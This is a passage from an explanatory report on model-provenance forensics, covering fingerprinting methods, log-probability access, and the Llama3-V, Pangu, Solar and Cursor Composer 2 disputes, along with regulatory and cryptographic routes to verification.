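Linear CKA compares Gram matrices. If the rows of a table H are the true final representations, their Gram matrix is HHᵀ, but the investigator gets H AᵀA Hᵀ. The score stays the same if A is a rotation, with or without an overall scale factor, but it can change under other maps, such as one that shrinks a single dimension (see the section on REEF).

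Applying CKA to the raw logits doesn't solve this, because W then takes the place of A. If the suspect has kept the source's W, the investigator can use the published matrix to recover the activations from the logits, but that assumes part of what the test is meant to establish. A measure that ignores every invertible linear map wouldn't help with REEF's 200 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, because such a map can turn almost any model's table into any other's, so unrelated models would match perfectly. For such a measure to work, the investigator would need more prompts than dimensions.

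A property of the final layers could in principle reduce A to a rotation. Most models rescale the last vector to a standard length, which places it on a sphere, before multiplying it by W. The multiplication stretches the sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses this ellipse to identify models. Someone who has the final layer's parameters can test whether a single full output lies on the model's ellipse. In experiments with four open-weight models, outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to the correct model's ellipse than to any other.

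An investigator who knew a closed model's ellipse could turn it back into a sphere, leaving only an unknown rotation, which CKA ignores. But finding the ellipse from outputs takes time proportional to the sixth power of the model's hidden size. Finlayson and colleagues found it for a model with a hidden size of 64. With a hidden size of 4,096, the same calculation would take about 69 billion times as long.

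### Which services still return log-probabilities

Providers had a reason to restrict this access because it could let outsiders extract parameters. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues independently published a very similar way to recover the final layer of commercial models. Finlayson and colleagues wrote that year that OpenAI appeared to have responded by making extraction much less efficient. They argued for keeping the access, since recovering the subspace doesn't reveal the rest of the model and lets customers check what they are paying for. Another reason to restrict access is that full probabilities can help outsiders reconstruct hidden prompts or train imitations.

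By late 2026, the newest models from OpenAI and Google mostly no longer offered log-probabilities. In its guide *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the log-probability options from any request that uses reasoning, the mode in which a model works through a problem before answering. Two of OpenAI's models can't run without reasoning.

| Model | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No, because reasoning is always on |
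| GPT-6.1 Sol | No, because reasoning is always on |
| GPT-6 Sol | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, according to a user in 2026 |
| Gemini 3 series | No, according to a reply on Google's forum |

Google had introduced log-probabilities on Vertex AI, its cloud service for developers, only in July 2025. That month, Dong (2025) described them in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* as a way to see why a model chose one word over another. In a later forum thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that the feature had worked for preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 and then stopped. The reply to J_Kvt in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* confirmed that the change was intentional but gave no reason.

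Security is a plausible motive. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) says that providers "presumably" restricted access to prevent such attacks. But OpenAI's rule depends on whether the model reasons, so the explanation may be partly technical. Hidden reasoning would hamper a likelihood comparison in any case, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning before it, and an investigator who can't see that reasoning can't give it to the source model.

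According to its reference, OpenAI's API offers log-probabilities for the model's own messages. Kim and Lee used this kind of information, but TRACE needs the probability of text that the investigator supplies. Someone who runs a suspected open-weight model with standard software such as vLLM can get both.

Finlayson and colleagues propose that services publish the order of the most likely tokens without the probabilities. A model's small hidden size restricts which orders it can produce. For example, a random matrix for seven tokens and a hidden size of 3 allowed only 352 of the 5,040 possible orders. They prove that it is computationally hard in general to construct another final matrix that fits a given set of orders. Publishing the complete order still leaks an approximate copy of W, but a suitably short list can identify the model without leaking one.

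The list would have to be much longer than the ones services have offered. For the open-weight model Olmo 3 8B, an ordering had to include the top 2,481 tokens to rule out the model's own instruction-tuned version. A user in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported getting only 20 from GPT-5.4. Complete orderings are also extremely sensitive to changes in the weights. After a single training step on Pythia-70M, the updated model could no longer produce any of the 100 complete orderings that the researchers had recorded. Such a signature can confirm that a service runs one exact model, but someone who copied the model could remove it with a trivial amount of fine-tuning.

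## Three public disputes over released models

Between 2024 and 2026, outsiders examined three open-weight models and accused their developers of presenting somebody else's model as their own. One accused team apologised, one company denied the charge, and in the most recent case the accuser apologised.

### Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5

On 29 May 2024 a student team released Llama3-V, a model that accepts images as well as text. The team consisted of Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, students at Stanford, and Mustafa Aljadery, who was at the University of Southern California. According to TMTPost's *Stanford AI Team Apologizes For Plagiarizing Chinese University's Model*, they claimed that the model performed as well as OpenAI's GPT-4V and had cost only 500 dollars to pretrain. Within days, outsiders alleged that the team had copied MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-weight model from Tsinghua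 University and the Chinese company ModelBest.

The first evidence came from the published files. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that the two models had nearly identical structure and code, with some variables renamed. They also shared a tokenizer, including special symbols that ModelBest had newly defined and that another developer would have had no reason to choose. A Hugging Face user called pzc163 added that Llama3-V's developers didn't seem to understand their own code. They mistook the single cross-attention layer connecting the image encoder to the language model for two layers of self-attention.

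None of this evidence shows that the team copied weights, because a developer can reuse someone else's code and tokenizer and still train a new model. Both models also used Meta's Llama 3, as their names suggest, so a match between their language models would have proved only that they shared that starting point.

The models' behaviour was stronger evidence. ModelBest's researchers had spent months scanning and annotating characters from the Qinghua Jian, ancient Chinese texts from the Warring States period, and had not published the data. On 2 June ModelBest confirmed that Llama3-V could also read these characters and that it made the same mistakes as MiniCPM.

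Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, since two independent models can both be right because they have both learned the characters. Suppose two models misread the same six characters, and each character has ten equally plausible wrong readings. Independent models would agree on all six wrong readings about once in a million. Chance agreement is more likely in practice, because characters that look alike tend to cause the same errors in different models. Even so, Llama3-V's ability to read the characters at all needed an explanation, because ModelBest had never released its training data.

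Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, use the case to illustrate the limits of tests based on answers. Such a test depends on having the right questions, and the source model's developer may be the only one who knows them. Zhang and Goldstein also point out that models of different origin can give nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts, though this matters less for rare characters than for everyday questions. Copying is the simplest explanation for the shared mistakes, matching code and special symbols together, although training on MiniCPM's outputs could in principle have passed on the mistakes without the weights.

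Sharma and Garg apologised on X on 3 June, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024). They conceded that "our architecture is very similar" to MiniCPM's, South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model* reports. They also regretted "not doing the full diligence" to check that the work was new, in the apology quoted in Zhu and Zhao's *Stanford students apologize for copying Chinese-developed open source AI model* (2024). Sharma said that Aljadery had written the code, and that he and Garg had asked Aljadery for the training code and proof of originality but received no answer, according to Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code*.

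The two students admitted a close resemblance and a failure to check, but didn't explain how the team had made the weights. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, publicly criticised the episode. Two years later, *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) treated substantial copying as established.

### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025. Huawei said that it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. On 4 July, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) on GitHub. The paper alleged that Huawei had instead converted Qwen2.5-14B, a dense model from Alibaba, into a mixture of experts and trained it further.

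Little is known about the accusers. The paper lists six names, but zhangxinyue (2025) describes an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. But both models' weights were public, so readers could check the calculations without trusting the accusers.

The statistic is the one that LeaFBench calls PDF. Each layer has four attention matrices: query, key, value and output. For each kind of matrix, the investigator computes the standard deviation of its entries in every layer, which gives one sequence of numbers per model. Write σ_l for the standard deviation at layer l, and μ and s for the mean and standard deviation of the whole sequence. The investigator normalises the sequence and correlates the two models' versions over their L layers:

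σ̂_l = (σ_l − μ) / s

ρ = (1/L) Σ_l σ̂_l(A) · σ̂_l(B)

If one model has fewer layers, the investigator stretches its sequence to match the other's length by linear interpolation. Because of the normalisation, only the shape of the curve affects the correlation. Suppose a source with four layers has standard deviations of 0.02, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.05, and a suspect has 0.04, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.09. The suspect's values are about twice as large, but they rise and fall at the same layers, and the correlation is 0.96.

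Yoon and colleagues chose attention matrices because upcycling can directly modify the feed-forward part of each layer, the part that a mixture of experts has several versions of. They avoided biases and layer-normalisation weights, which someone copying a model can easily change.

The correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B was 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the keys, 0.939 for the values and 0.973 for the outputs, averaging 0.927. Most pairs in a comparison of twelve models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves of several known derivatives stayed close to those of their source models. The most relevant derivative was Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba had upcycled from a 1.8-billion-parameter model. Yoon and colleagues also found that Pangu's feed-forward matrices followed Qwen's pattern closely, although two models within the Qwen family differed substantially from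 each other on this measure.

The accusers also pointed to a copyright notice in Huawei's published code that named "The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". This is good evidence that Huawei reused some code, but it doesn't directly show where the weights came from.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and had original features in its architecture, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab acknowledged that the developers had referred to other open-source code, but said they had followed the relevant standards. Their use of that code would explain the copyright notice but not the correlation.

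A correlation of 0.927 is hard to interpret on its own because unrelated models don't score zero. In the four-layer example, a third model whose standard deviations rise with depth (0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05) has a correlation of 0.80 with the source. Any two models whose curves share a general trend will score well above zero, which fits the background of 0.3 to 0.7. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that people argued about "a bare 0.927" for days before they saw it beside that background.

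Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues describe as natural variation among models that share training infrastructure and methods. If shared training methods can produce a correlation of 0.9, a developer who closely followed Alibaba's published design and training choices might also score high without copying any weights. It would be surprising, however, for all four attention matrices and the feed-forward matrices to agree so well this way, and twelve models are too few to show how often it happens.

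Zhang and Goldstein criticise PDF and similar fingerprints for giving a similarity score that can't be used to decide whether models are related until somebody calibrates a threshold. Yoon and colleagues computed p-values for their correlations, but the usual p-value is the probability of a correlation at least that high between sequences with no underlying relationship, and the curves of unrelated models tend to correlate anyway. For a model with 48 layers, the usual formula gives a p-value of about 0.0003 for a correlation of 0.5, even though 0.5 is in the middle of the range for unrelated models.

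Zhang and Goldstein's own method tests a more specific coincidence. The investigator finds the rotation that best aligns the two models' embeddings for the tokens they share, then looks for the reordering of dimensions closest to that rotation. If d is the number of dimensions and t measures how well the rotation and the reordering agree, with a maximum of d, the p-value is

p = d! · exp(−t²/2)

The factor d! allows for the investigator having searched every possible order. When d is 4,096, a t of 244 gives a value above 1, which is no evidence. A t of 300 gives a p-value with more than 6,000 zeros after the decimal point. Independently trained models should fall far short of a t of 300, whatever general trend their layers follow. The method also works on models with different tokenizers, such as Pangu and Qwen.

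PDF ranked first on LeaFBench, which is evidence that it can find ordinary derivatives, but an upcycled model trained on trillions more tokens is a much harder case. Yoon and colleagues warn that the statistic may fail on models below a billion parameters, but that limitation doesn't affect this case.

Their paper claims much more than its statistic can support. It accuses Huawei of possible fabrication in its technical report and suggests that core contributors probably knew of the misconduct, which a correlation between weights can't show. The paper is also inconsistent about a figure that matters to its argument, giving Pangu's training data as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another.

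The accusers' analysis disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found a copy in the Wayback Machine. Huawei did not withdraw its denial in the exchange, and Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could repeat the calculations. The correlations are substantial evidence that Pangu inherited weights from Qwen, but on their own they don't rule out a shared training recipe. A method that matches individual dimensions, such as AWM, would be a better test of copying, and Huawei's training records could show whether training started from Qwen's weights.

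### Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air

On 30 December 2025 the South Korean company Upstage presented Solar Open 100B, a 100-billion-parameter model. It was Upstage's entry in a government project whose rules required teams to build their models from scratch. Five teams were competing, and one was to be eliminated after an evaluation in January. On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, the chief executive of the startup Sionic AI, publicly claimed that Solar was a derivative of GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

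KoreaTechDesk reports that Ko's main evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8 per cent between the two models' layer-normalisation weights. After a model rescales a vector to a standard size, it multiplies each dimension by one of these learned weights. The weights usually start at 1, and in many models they stay positive and fairly close to one another after training. Two such sets of weights have a high cosine similarity even if their models are unrelated.

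Take two models with four dimensions:

a = (0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1)

b = (0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1)

The dot product is 0.81 + 0.99 + 0.99 + 1.21 = 4.00. Each vector has a squared length of 4.04, so the cosine similarity is 4.00 / 4.04 = 0.99. Yet whether a value in a is high or low doesn't help predict the corresponding value in b. Reordering b's values never brings the cosine below 0.98.

Pearson correlation removes the shared direction by subtracting each vector's average before computing the cosine. Both averages are 1, so subtracting them leaves (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The products of matching entries are 0.01, −0.01, −0.01 and 0.01, which sum to 0, so the correlation is 0.

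The size of the false match depends on how much the values vary. Suppose the vectors have averages ā and b̄ and standard deviations s_a and s_b, and their variations are uncorrelated. The cosine is then

cos(a, b) = ā b̄ / √((ā² + s_a²)(b̄² + s_b²))

If both standard deviations are 10 per cent of the average, the cosine is 0.99, as in the example. If both are 23 per cent, the cosine is still 0.95.

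Upstage answered on 2 January with a public session for about 70 people from industry and government, which it also streamed online. Digital Today reports that Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints, the versions of a model that a developer saves during training. These records are evidence of where training began, because a model that starts from random numbers predicts text very badly at first and improves gradually, while one that starts from another model's weights should predict well from the beginning.

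Kim called the layer-normalisation match a statistical illusion and likened it to opening two English dictionaries and remarking on how similar they are, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. Upstage had repeated the comparison with Pearson correlation and found no matching pattern. Kim also compared the tokenizers. Solar's vocabulary had 196,000 entries and GLM's about 150,000, and they shared only about 80,000, or 41 per cent of Solar's. He said tokenizers of the same family usually overlap by more than 70 per cent. The tokenizer comparison is weaker evidence than the training records, since a developer can replace the tokenizer of a copied model.

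One of Kim's arguments was wrong. He said that because the disputed weights make up about 0.0004 per cent of the model, the other 99.9996 per cent was completely different from other models. The small share shows only how little of the model Ko had examined, not whether the rest matches.

Ko deleted his report but added that the models' token embeddings had virtually the same distribution, which he attributed to their similar structure and training code. He also claimed that Upstage had used most of GLM's training code without credit. Upstage replied that it could not have copied Zhipu's training code because major developers don't publish theirs. It acknowledged that its inference code, which runs the finished model, used parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase, and it corrected the licence notice. As in the Pangu dispute, questions about code had become mixed up with a claim about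 weights.

Kevin Ko, a machine-learning researcher at the Korean company Kakao, posted his conclusion that Solar did not derive from GLM. Other people could repeat his comparison with models unrelated to the dispute. The most detailed published comparison is *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, a correction from the accuser's own company, Sionic AI. It adds two controls: INTELLECT-3, a documented fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE, an independent Microsoft model with the same number of dimensions as Solar and GLM. The table gives each pair's scores at the layer where their cosine similarity was highest.

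| Pair | Known relation | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Source and derivative | about 1.00 | about 1.00 |
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and Solar | Independent | about 0.99 | about 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | Independent | about 0.99 | about 0.02 |

Solar's cosine similarity to Microsoft's model is as high as its cosine similarity to GLM. Pearson correlation distinguishes the pair containing the true derivative from all the other pairs.

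Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM. If Solar had inherited GLM's layers, pairs of layers in the same position should match better than other pairs. The average cosine was 0.950 for pairs in the same position and 0.940 for the rest, and the average Pearson correlations were 0.013 and 0.011. A copied block of layers that had moved up or down would have produced a line of higher values, but there was none.

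INTELLECT-3's perfect score could have meant only that its developers left the normalisation weights untouched during fine-tuning, as some developers do. Sionic AI checked and found that training had altered more than 90 per cent of the values in the first three layers and fewer than 10 per cent from the fourteenth layer on. The changes were tiny. Much heavier training could move a model further from its source, so this one result can't establish what score to expect from every derivative.

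A correlation near zero doesn't prove that Solar is independent, because a copyist could bring the Pearson correlation close to zero by reordering the dimensions, and the cosine would stay high. AWM can undo this kind of reordering. Sionic AI concludes only that layer-normalisation weights are not enough to show whether Solar is independent, and recommends HuRef and REEF for further analysis. Upstage's training records provide some of the missing evidence.

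Ko apologised on 3 January, two days after his first post. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* quotes his explanation that he had wanted to alert the public quickly, before further internal checks and cross-verification. The science minister, Baek Kyunghoon, said Upstage had presented evidence based on data and thanked both chief executives for the debate. A comparison with Phi, which was already public, would have exposed the problem before Ko posted.

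### How strangers made the charges and tested them

Bin Adil and Aamir designed modelDNA to reduce the risk of such mistakes, and they regard a false accusation as worse than a missed derivative. Their tool compares samples of a suspect model's weights with those of 37 known base models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes of the roughly 15 gigabytes of weights and takes about two minutes. It shows every score beside the scores of unrelated models. It reports a match only if it estimates the probability of derivation to be at least 0.90, and it describes estimates from 0.50 up to 0.90 as suggestive but unresolved.

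Normalisation weights are one of the four kinds of evidence modelDNA uses, so they can still be useful evidence when an investigator knows how unrelated models score. In a test on 15 models with documented parents, it identified all 13 parents that were among the candidates and made no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs. That is too few pairs to rule out a false positive rate of 2 or 3 per cent.

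In the Llama3-V dispute, a user outside both projects could inspect the released files and make an accusation, and others could test both models on the same images. Public weights let an anonymous group accuse Huawei, and they let any reader recompute the group's correlations and those of unrelated models. Ko could compare Solar with GLM without Upstage's permission, and other researchers could show that an unrelated model scored just as high. Some of the most useful evidence, such as ModelBest's unpublished characters and Upstage's training logs, still came from the parties themselves.

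## Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5: a closed product built on an open-weight model

Composer 2 is a programming model from Cursor, a company best known for its code editor. Its weights are unpublished, unlike those of Llama3-V, Pangu, Solar and the models they supposedly came from, and customers can use it only through Cursor's products. In March 2026 outsiders found out that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

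### How the origin became known

Cursor released Composer 2 on 19 March. Its announcement mentioned continued pretraining and reinforcement learning but not the model Cursor had started from. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer who posts as Fynn identified that model within hours. Fynn sent the Cursor editor's traffic through a debug proxy, a program on the user's computer that displays requests before passing them on. One request was for a model called "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The name evidently refers to Kimi K2.5 and reinforcement learning, and 0317 may mean 17 March, two days before the release.

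The identifier shows which model the editor requested, but not which weights the server ran. A company can give a model any name, although Cursor had no obvious reason to name its own product after another company's. Fynn noted that the previous version, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it again.

The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports instead that Moonshot employees discovered the origin by examining the model. Vibecoded's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*, a weaker source, reports that one of them, named Du, posted that the tokenizer matched Kimi's and complained about licence fees, and that the post later disappeared. Both accounts may be true, since employees could have checked the model after seeing Fynn's post.

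Cursor and Moonshot both confirmed that Composer 2 was built on a Kimi model. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, did so within hours, and the co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned the base. On 20 March Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that its model had provided the foundation, in a statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also names K2.5 and explains that Cursor chose it for its running performance and its results on internal tests, including how well it predicted Cursor's own code.

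The evidence in these accounts was a stray identifier, reportedly a matching tokenizer, and an admission, which the source model's developer confirmed. None of the accounts mentions a fingerprint test like those described in earlier sections.

It is less clear whether Cursor broke the licence. Moonshot had released K2.5 under the permissive MIT licence with one added clause. Willison (2026) recalls in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot introduced this clause with K2 in July 2025. It requires commercial products that use the model or a derivative to display the model's name, here "Kimi K2.5", prominently in the user interface if they have more than 100 million monthly users or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue. Cursor had about a million daily users, but in November 2025 it had announced annualised revenue of more than a billion dollars, or over 80 million a month.

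The public licence alone would therefore have required Cursor to display the name. But Moonshot said that Cursor used K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership". A private agreement can replace the terms of a public licence, and outsiders can't tell whether this one did.

### An open source model and a closed suspect

An investigator could download K2.5 and read all its weights but had no such access to Composer 2. This ruled out HuRef, AWM and REEF, which each need the same kind of measurement from both models.

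With access to both, these methods might well have found the connection. Composer 2 is a derivative in the sense used here, since Cursor started from K2.5's weights and trained them further. Robinson said that the base accounted for about a quarter of the total compute, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much as the original. This ratio measures training effort and doesn't mean that three quarters of the weights are new. Apart from some layers that Cursor added to make the model respond faster, the weights began at Kimi's values, but reinforcement learning updated all of them. It is uncertain how much of a fingerprint survives so much training. AWM recognised Qwen2.5-Coder after 5.5 trillion further tokens, but that was less than a third of the roughly 18 trillion Alibaba had used to pretrain the base model.

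LLMPrint and the multiple-choice test suit this situation better, because an investigator could use K2.5's weights to build the prompts and then send them to Composer 2. Building the prompts would take a lot of computing power. K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, which take up about a terabyte at one byte each, and LLMPrint needed 60 hours on a graphics card to build prompts for a model less than a hundredth of K2.5's size.

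The investigator would not control the whole prompt either, because Cursor's software adds a system message, tool descriptions and information about recent files. Cursor also trained Composer 2 to use those tools and write in a particular style, which could suppress or change the small preferences that the test prompts are designed to reveal. A negative result would therefore be weak evidence that Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 are unrelated.

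Outsiders can examine a service's tokenizer more easily if the service reports how many tokens each request used. Suppose one tokenizer divides a sentence into 37 tokens and another divides it into 41. If the service's counts match the first tokenizer's on hundreds of varied texts, the service probably uses that tokenizer. As with Llama3-V, though, a matching tokenizer doesn't prove that anyone copied weights.

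Fynn advised Cursor to "at least rename the model ID". If Cursor had done that before the release, outsiders would have had much less evidence of the model's origin. Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, also uses K2.5 as its base, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

### Recovering a model from a running machine

A company can encrypt a model's files on disk, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt the weights into memory to run the model. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) presents ZEN, a tool from the Georgia Institute of Technology that recovers models from a copy of that memory.

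The investigator copies the machine's entire physical memory while the model is running. ZEN finds the weights, the types of layers and the connections between them, then looks for the compiled Python functions that make the layers work. For one modified object-detection model, of the kind a drone might carry, ZEN found 59,054 functions and narrowed them down to the 342 that belonged to the model.

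ZEN then compares the suspect with each model in a library of known base models, giving each pair one similarity score for structure and another for code. The published results fit a weighting of one quarter for structure and three quarters for code. The drone example's true base is YOLOv5, part of the YOLO family of models that locate objects in images. It scored 0.82 for structure and 0.98 for code against YOLOv5, so its combined score is 0.25 × 0.82 + 0.75 × 0.98 = 0.94. The table shows why the code matters.

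| Suspect | Compared with | Structure | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-SPD | YOLOv8, its documented base | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| YOLOv8-SPD | YOLOv5 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 | Llama 2 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 | YOLOv5 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

Judged by structure alone, YOLOv8-SPD would have gone to the wrong base, and Llama 3, a language model, scores 0.54 against an object detector.

ZEN identified the expected base for all 21 models in the test. Seven of these were the base models themselves, and the other 14 were customised models, which are harder to identify. Even if ZEN's true error rate were 19 per cent, it would still get all 14 right about one time in twenty. The library contained the expected base for all 21 models, so the test doesn't show how often ZEN would wrongly match a model whose base is missing.

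ZEN's 100 per cent accuracy also doesn't measure how well it detects copied weights, which is the issue in most disputes over copied models. ZEN looks for a base without comparing the values of the weights, so a high score can mean that a developer reused the code but trained new weights. For example, Oygenblik and colleagues count Llama 3 as a customised version of Llama 2 because its design and code are similar, although Meta trained it separately. LeaFBench, by contrast, treats Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 as separate starting points.

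This is still useful when the licence covers the code. In a staged example, Oygenblik and colleagues treated YOLOv10, a legitimate extension of YOLOv8, as a suspect. YOLOv10 scored 0.34 for structure but 0.92 for code, and ZEN found program modules in it from Ultralytics, the company behind YOLOv8. To check whether a developer copied weights, an investigator could use HuRef or AWM to compare the weights that ZEN recovers.

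ZEN also generates patches that let an investigator run the recovered model on another machine. The rebuilt image models were as accurate as the originals. For the Llama models, the researchers used a looser test, checking by hand whether the output on 100 samples looked reasonable.

The method needs an intact memory image and a model that runs in a common Python framework on a known operating system and graphics card. Hardware that encrypts memory could block the method. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters and ran on a single machine, whereas a service the size of Composer 2 may spread its weights across many machines.

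Georgia Tech expects security analysts and companies that suspect licence infringement to use ZEN. They need lawful control of the machine that runs the model, for instance because a vendor installed the model on a device they own or because the authorities have seized the machine. A Cursor subscriber controls only the editor on their own computer, and the model runs elsewhere. ZEN is a working prototype, but its published results come from the researchers' own experiments, not from a real dispute.

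### Access requested by the European Commission

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission may request access to a model through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code. The article doesn't mention weights, but "other technical means" could include running a fingerprint test on them. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

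The provider must comply or risk a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Moonshot or an interested developer could complain to the Commission but could not use this power themselves.

The Commission may evaluate a model only to check whether the provider complies with the Act, after a request for information has proved insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. It can't do so just to settle a dispute over copying. But a model's origin can matter for both permitted purposes. If a provider conceals that it started from another company's model, its required technical documentation may be wrong. A risk found in the original model may also affect the one built on it.

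Whether Article 92 would cover Composer 2 is debatable. Sanger told Bloomberg that the model would not be able to write poems or help with taxes, which suggests a specialised tool, but it is built on K2.5, a general model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model counts as a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. By Robinson's estimate, Cursor used about nine times that threshold.

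The Commission has been able to use these powers only since 2 August 2026. It is not publicly known to have used them to establish whether one model derives from another.

### Disclosure ordered by a court

A court can give an investigator the most complete view, because it can order a company to disclose both a model's weights and the records of how they were produced. Upstage voluntarily showed its training logs and checkpoints in the Solar dispute. A court could require an unwilling company to produce such records and its internal messages, usually under a confidentiality order that limits access to lawyers and independent experts.

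Only a party to a legal case can normally ask for this, and they need some evidence first. In the United States, a claimant must describe facts that make the claim plausible before disclosure begins, and the material requested must be relevant and proportionate to the case. In the European Union, the 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights lets courts order an opponent to produce evidence if the claimant has already presented the evidence reasonably available to them.

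Output-only tests and leaked identifiers may be too weak to prove derivation but strong enough to persuade a judge to order access to the weights. The claimant also needs a legal right to enforce. Courts have not settled how far copyright protects model weights, so a developer might have to rely on its licence or on trade-secret law, which is a poor fit for weights it has published. In the Composer 2 case, the obvious claimant was Moonshot, which said that Cursor's use was authorised.

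Courts already order AI companies to disclose internal material. In the copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, OpenAI let the newspaper's experts search its training data on controlled computers, and the court later ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Those disclosures concerned the use and reproduction of articles. There is no well-known case in which a court has ordered a comparison of two language models' weights to decide whether one derives from the other.

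### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A company may be willing to show that its model is independent but not to let a rival's expert see the weights. To solve this, Xu and Sheng, who use refusal vectors as fingerprints, propose combining a zero-knowledge proof with a short code called a SimHash.

To compute a SimHash, one draws random planes through the space containing the fingerprint and records one bit per plane to show which side the fingerprint is on. Two fingerprints 30 degrees apart have a one-in-six chance (30/180) of falling on different sides of a random plane, so about 100 of 120 bits will agree. At 90 degrees, which is typical of unrelated models, only about 60 will agree. Two fingerprints can therefore be compared approximately from their SimHashes, without revealing the full fingerprints.

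The codes lose some of the information in the full fingerprints. For a quantised copy of Llama-3.1-8B and a model distilled into the same base, the full fingerprints had a similarity of 0.568, but the codes had a similarity of only 0.203. For a fine-tuned and a pruned version, the figures were 0.332 and 0.078. Xu and Sheng still assigned every derivative in their main test to the right family using the codes alone.

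The investigator, or anyone else, would see only the code and a proof that the owner computed it correctly from the private weights. Xu and Sheng present this part as a theoretical framework. HuRef's similar proposal, described earlier, uses the weights directly, whereas computing a refusal vector requires running the model on many prompts. For 500 prompts of 20 tokens each, a model with 32 billion active parameters performs about 640 trillion arithmetic operations, and proving that a calculation was done correctly usually takes far more computation than doing it.

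An honest calculation can also mislead, because a copyist who has reordered a model's dimensions could truthfully prove that the copy's refusal vector is nearly unrelated to the source's. HuRef's invariant terms are therefore a better choice here. The proof also has to be tied to the model that customers use, or a company could supply a proof for a model that wasn't copied and run another one. Publishing a cryptographic commitment would fix the weights without revealing them, but the company would still have to prove that its service uses those weights.

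Secure hardware could make this easier. Some processors can run a program in encrypted memory and sign a report of what they loaded. The company and the investigator could agree on a comparison program, load it together with both models, and release only the similarity score. The signed report would show that the agreed program had run on a particular set of weights, and similar reports from the machines that serve customers could show that those machines use the same weights. The investigator would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the company would have to agree to the comparison unless a court or regulator compelled it.

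Such hardware is on sale, but using it to match model fingerprints is still a proposal, as is the zero-knowledge approach. The memory encryption that protects the weights during such a test could also prevent an investigator from recovering them with ZEN.

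## Kimi K3: testing a released model for distillation from closed ones

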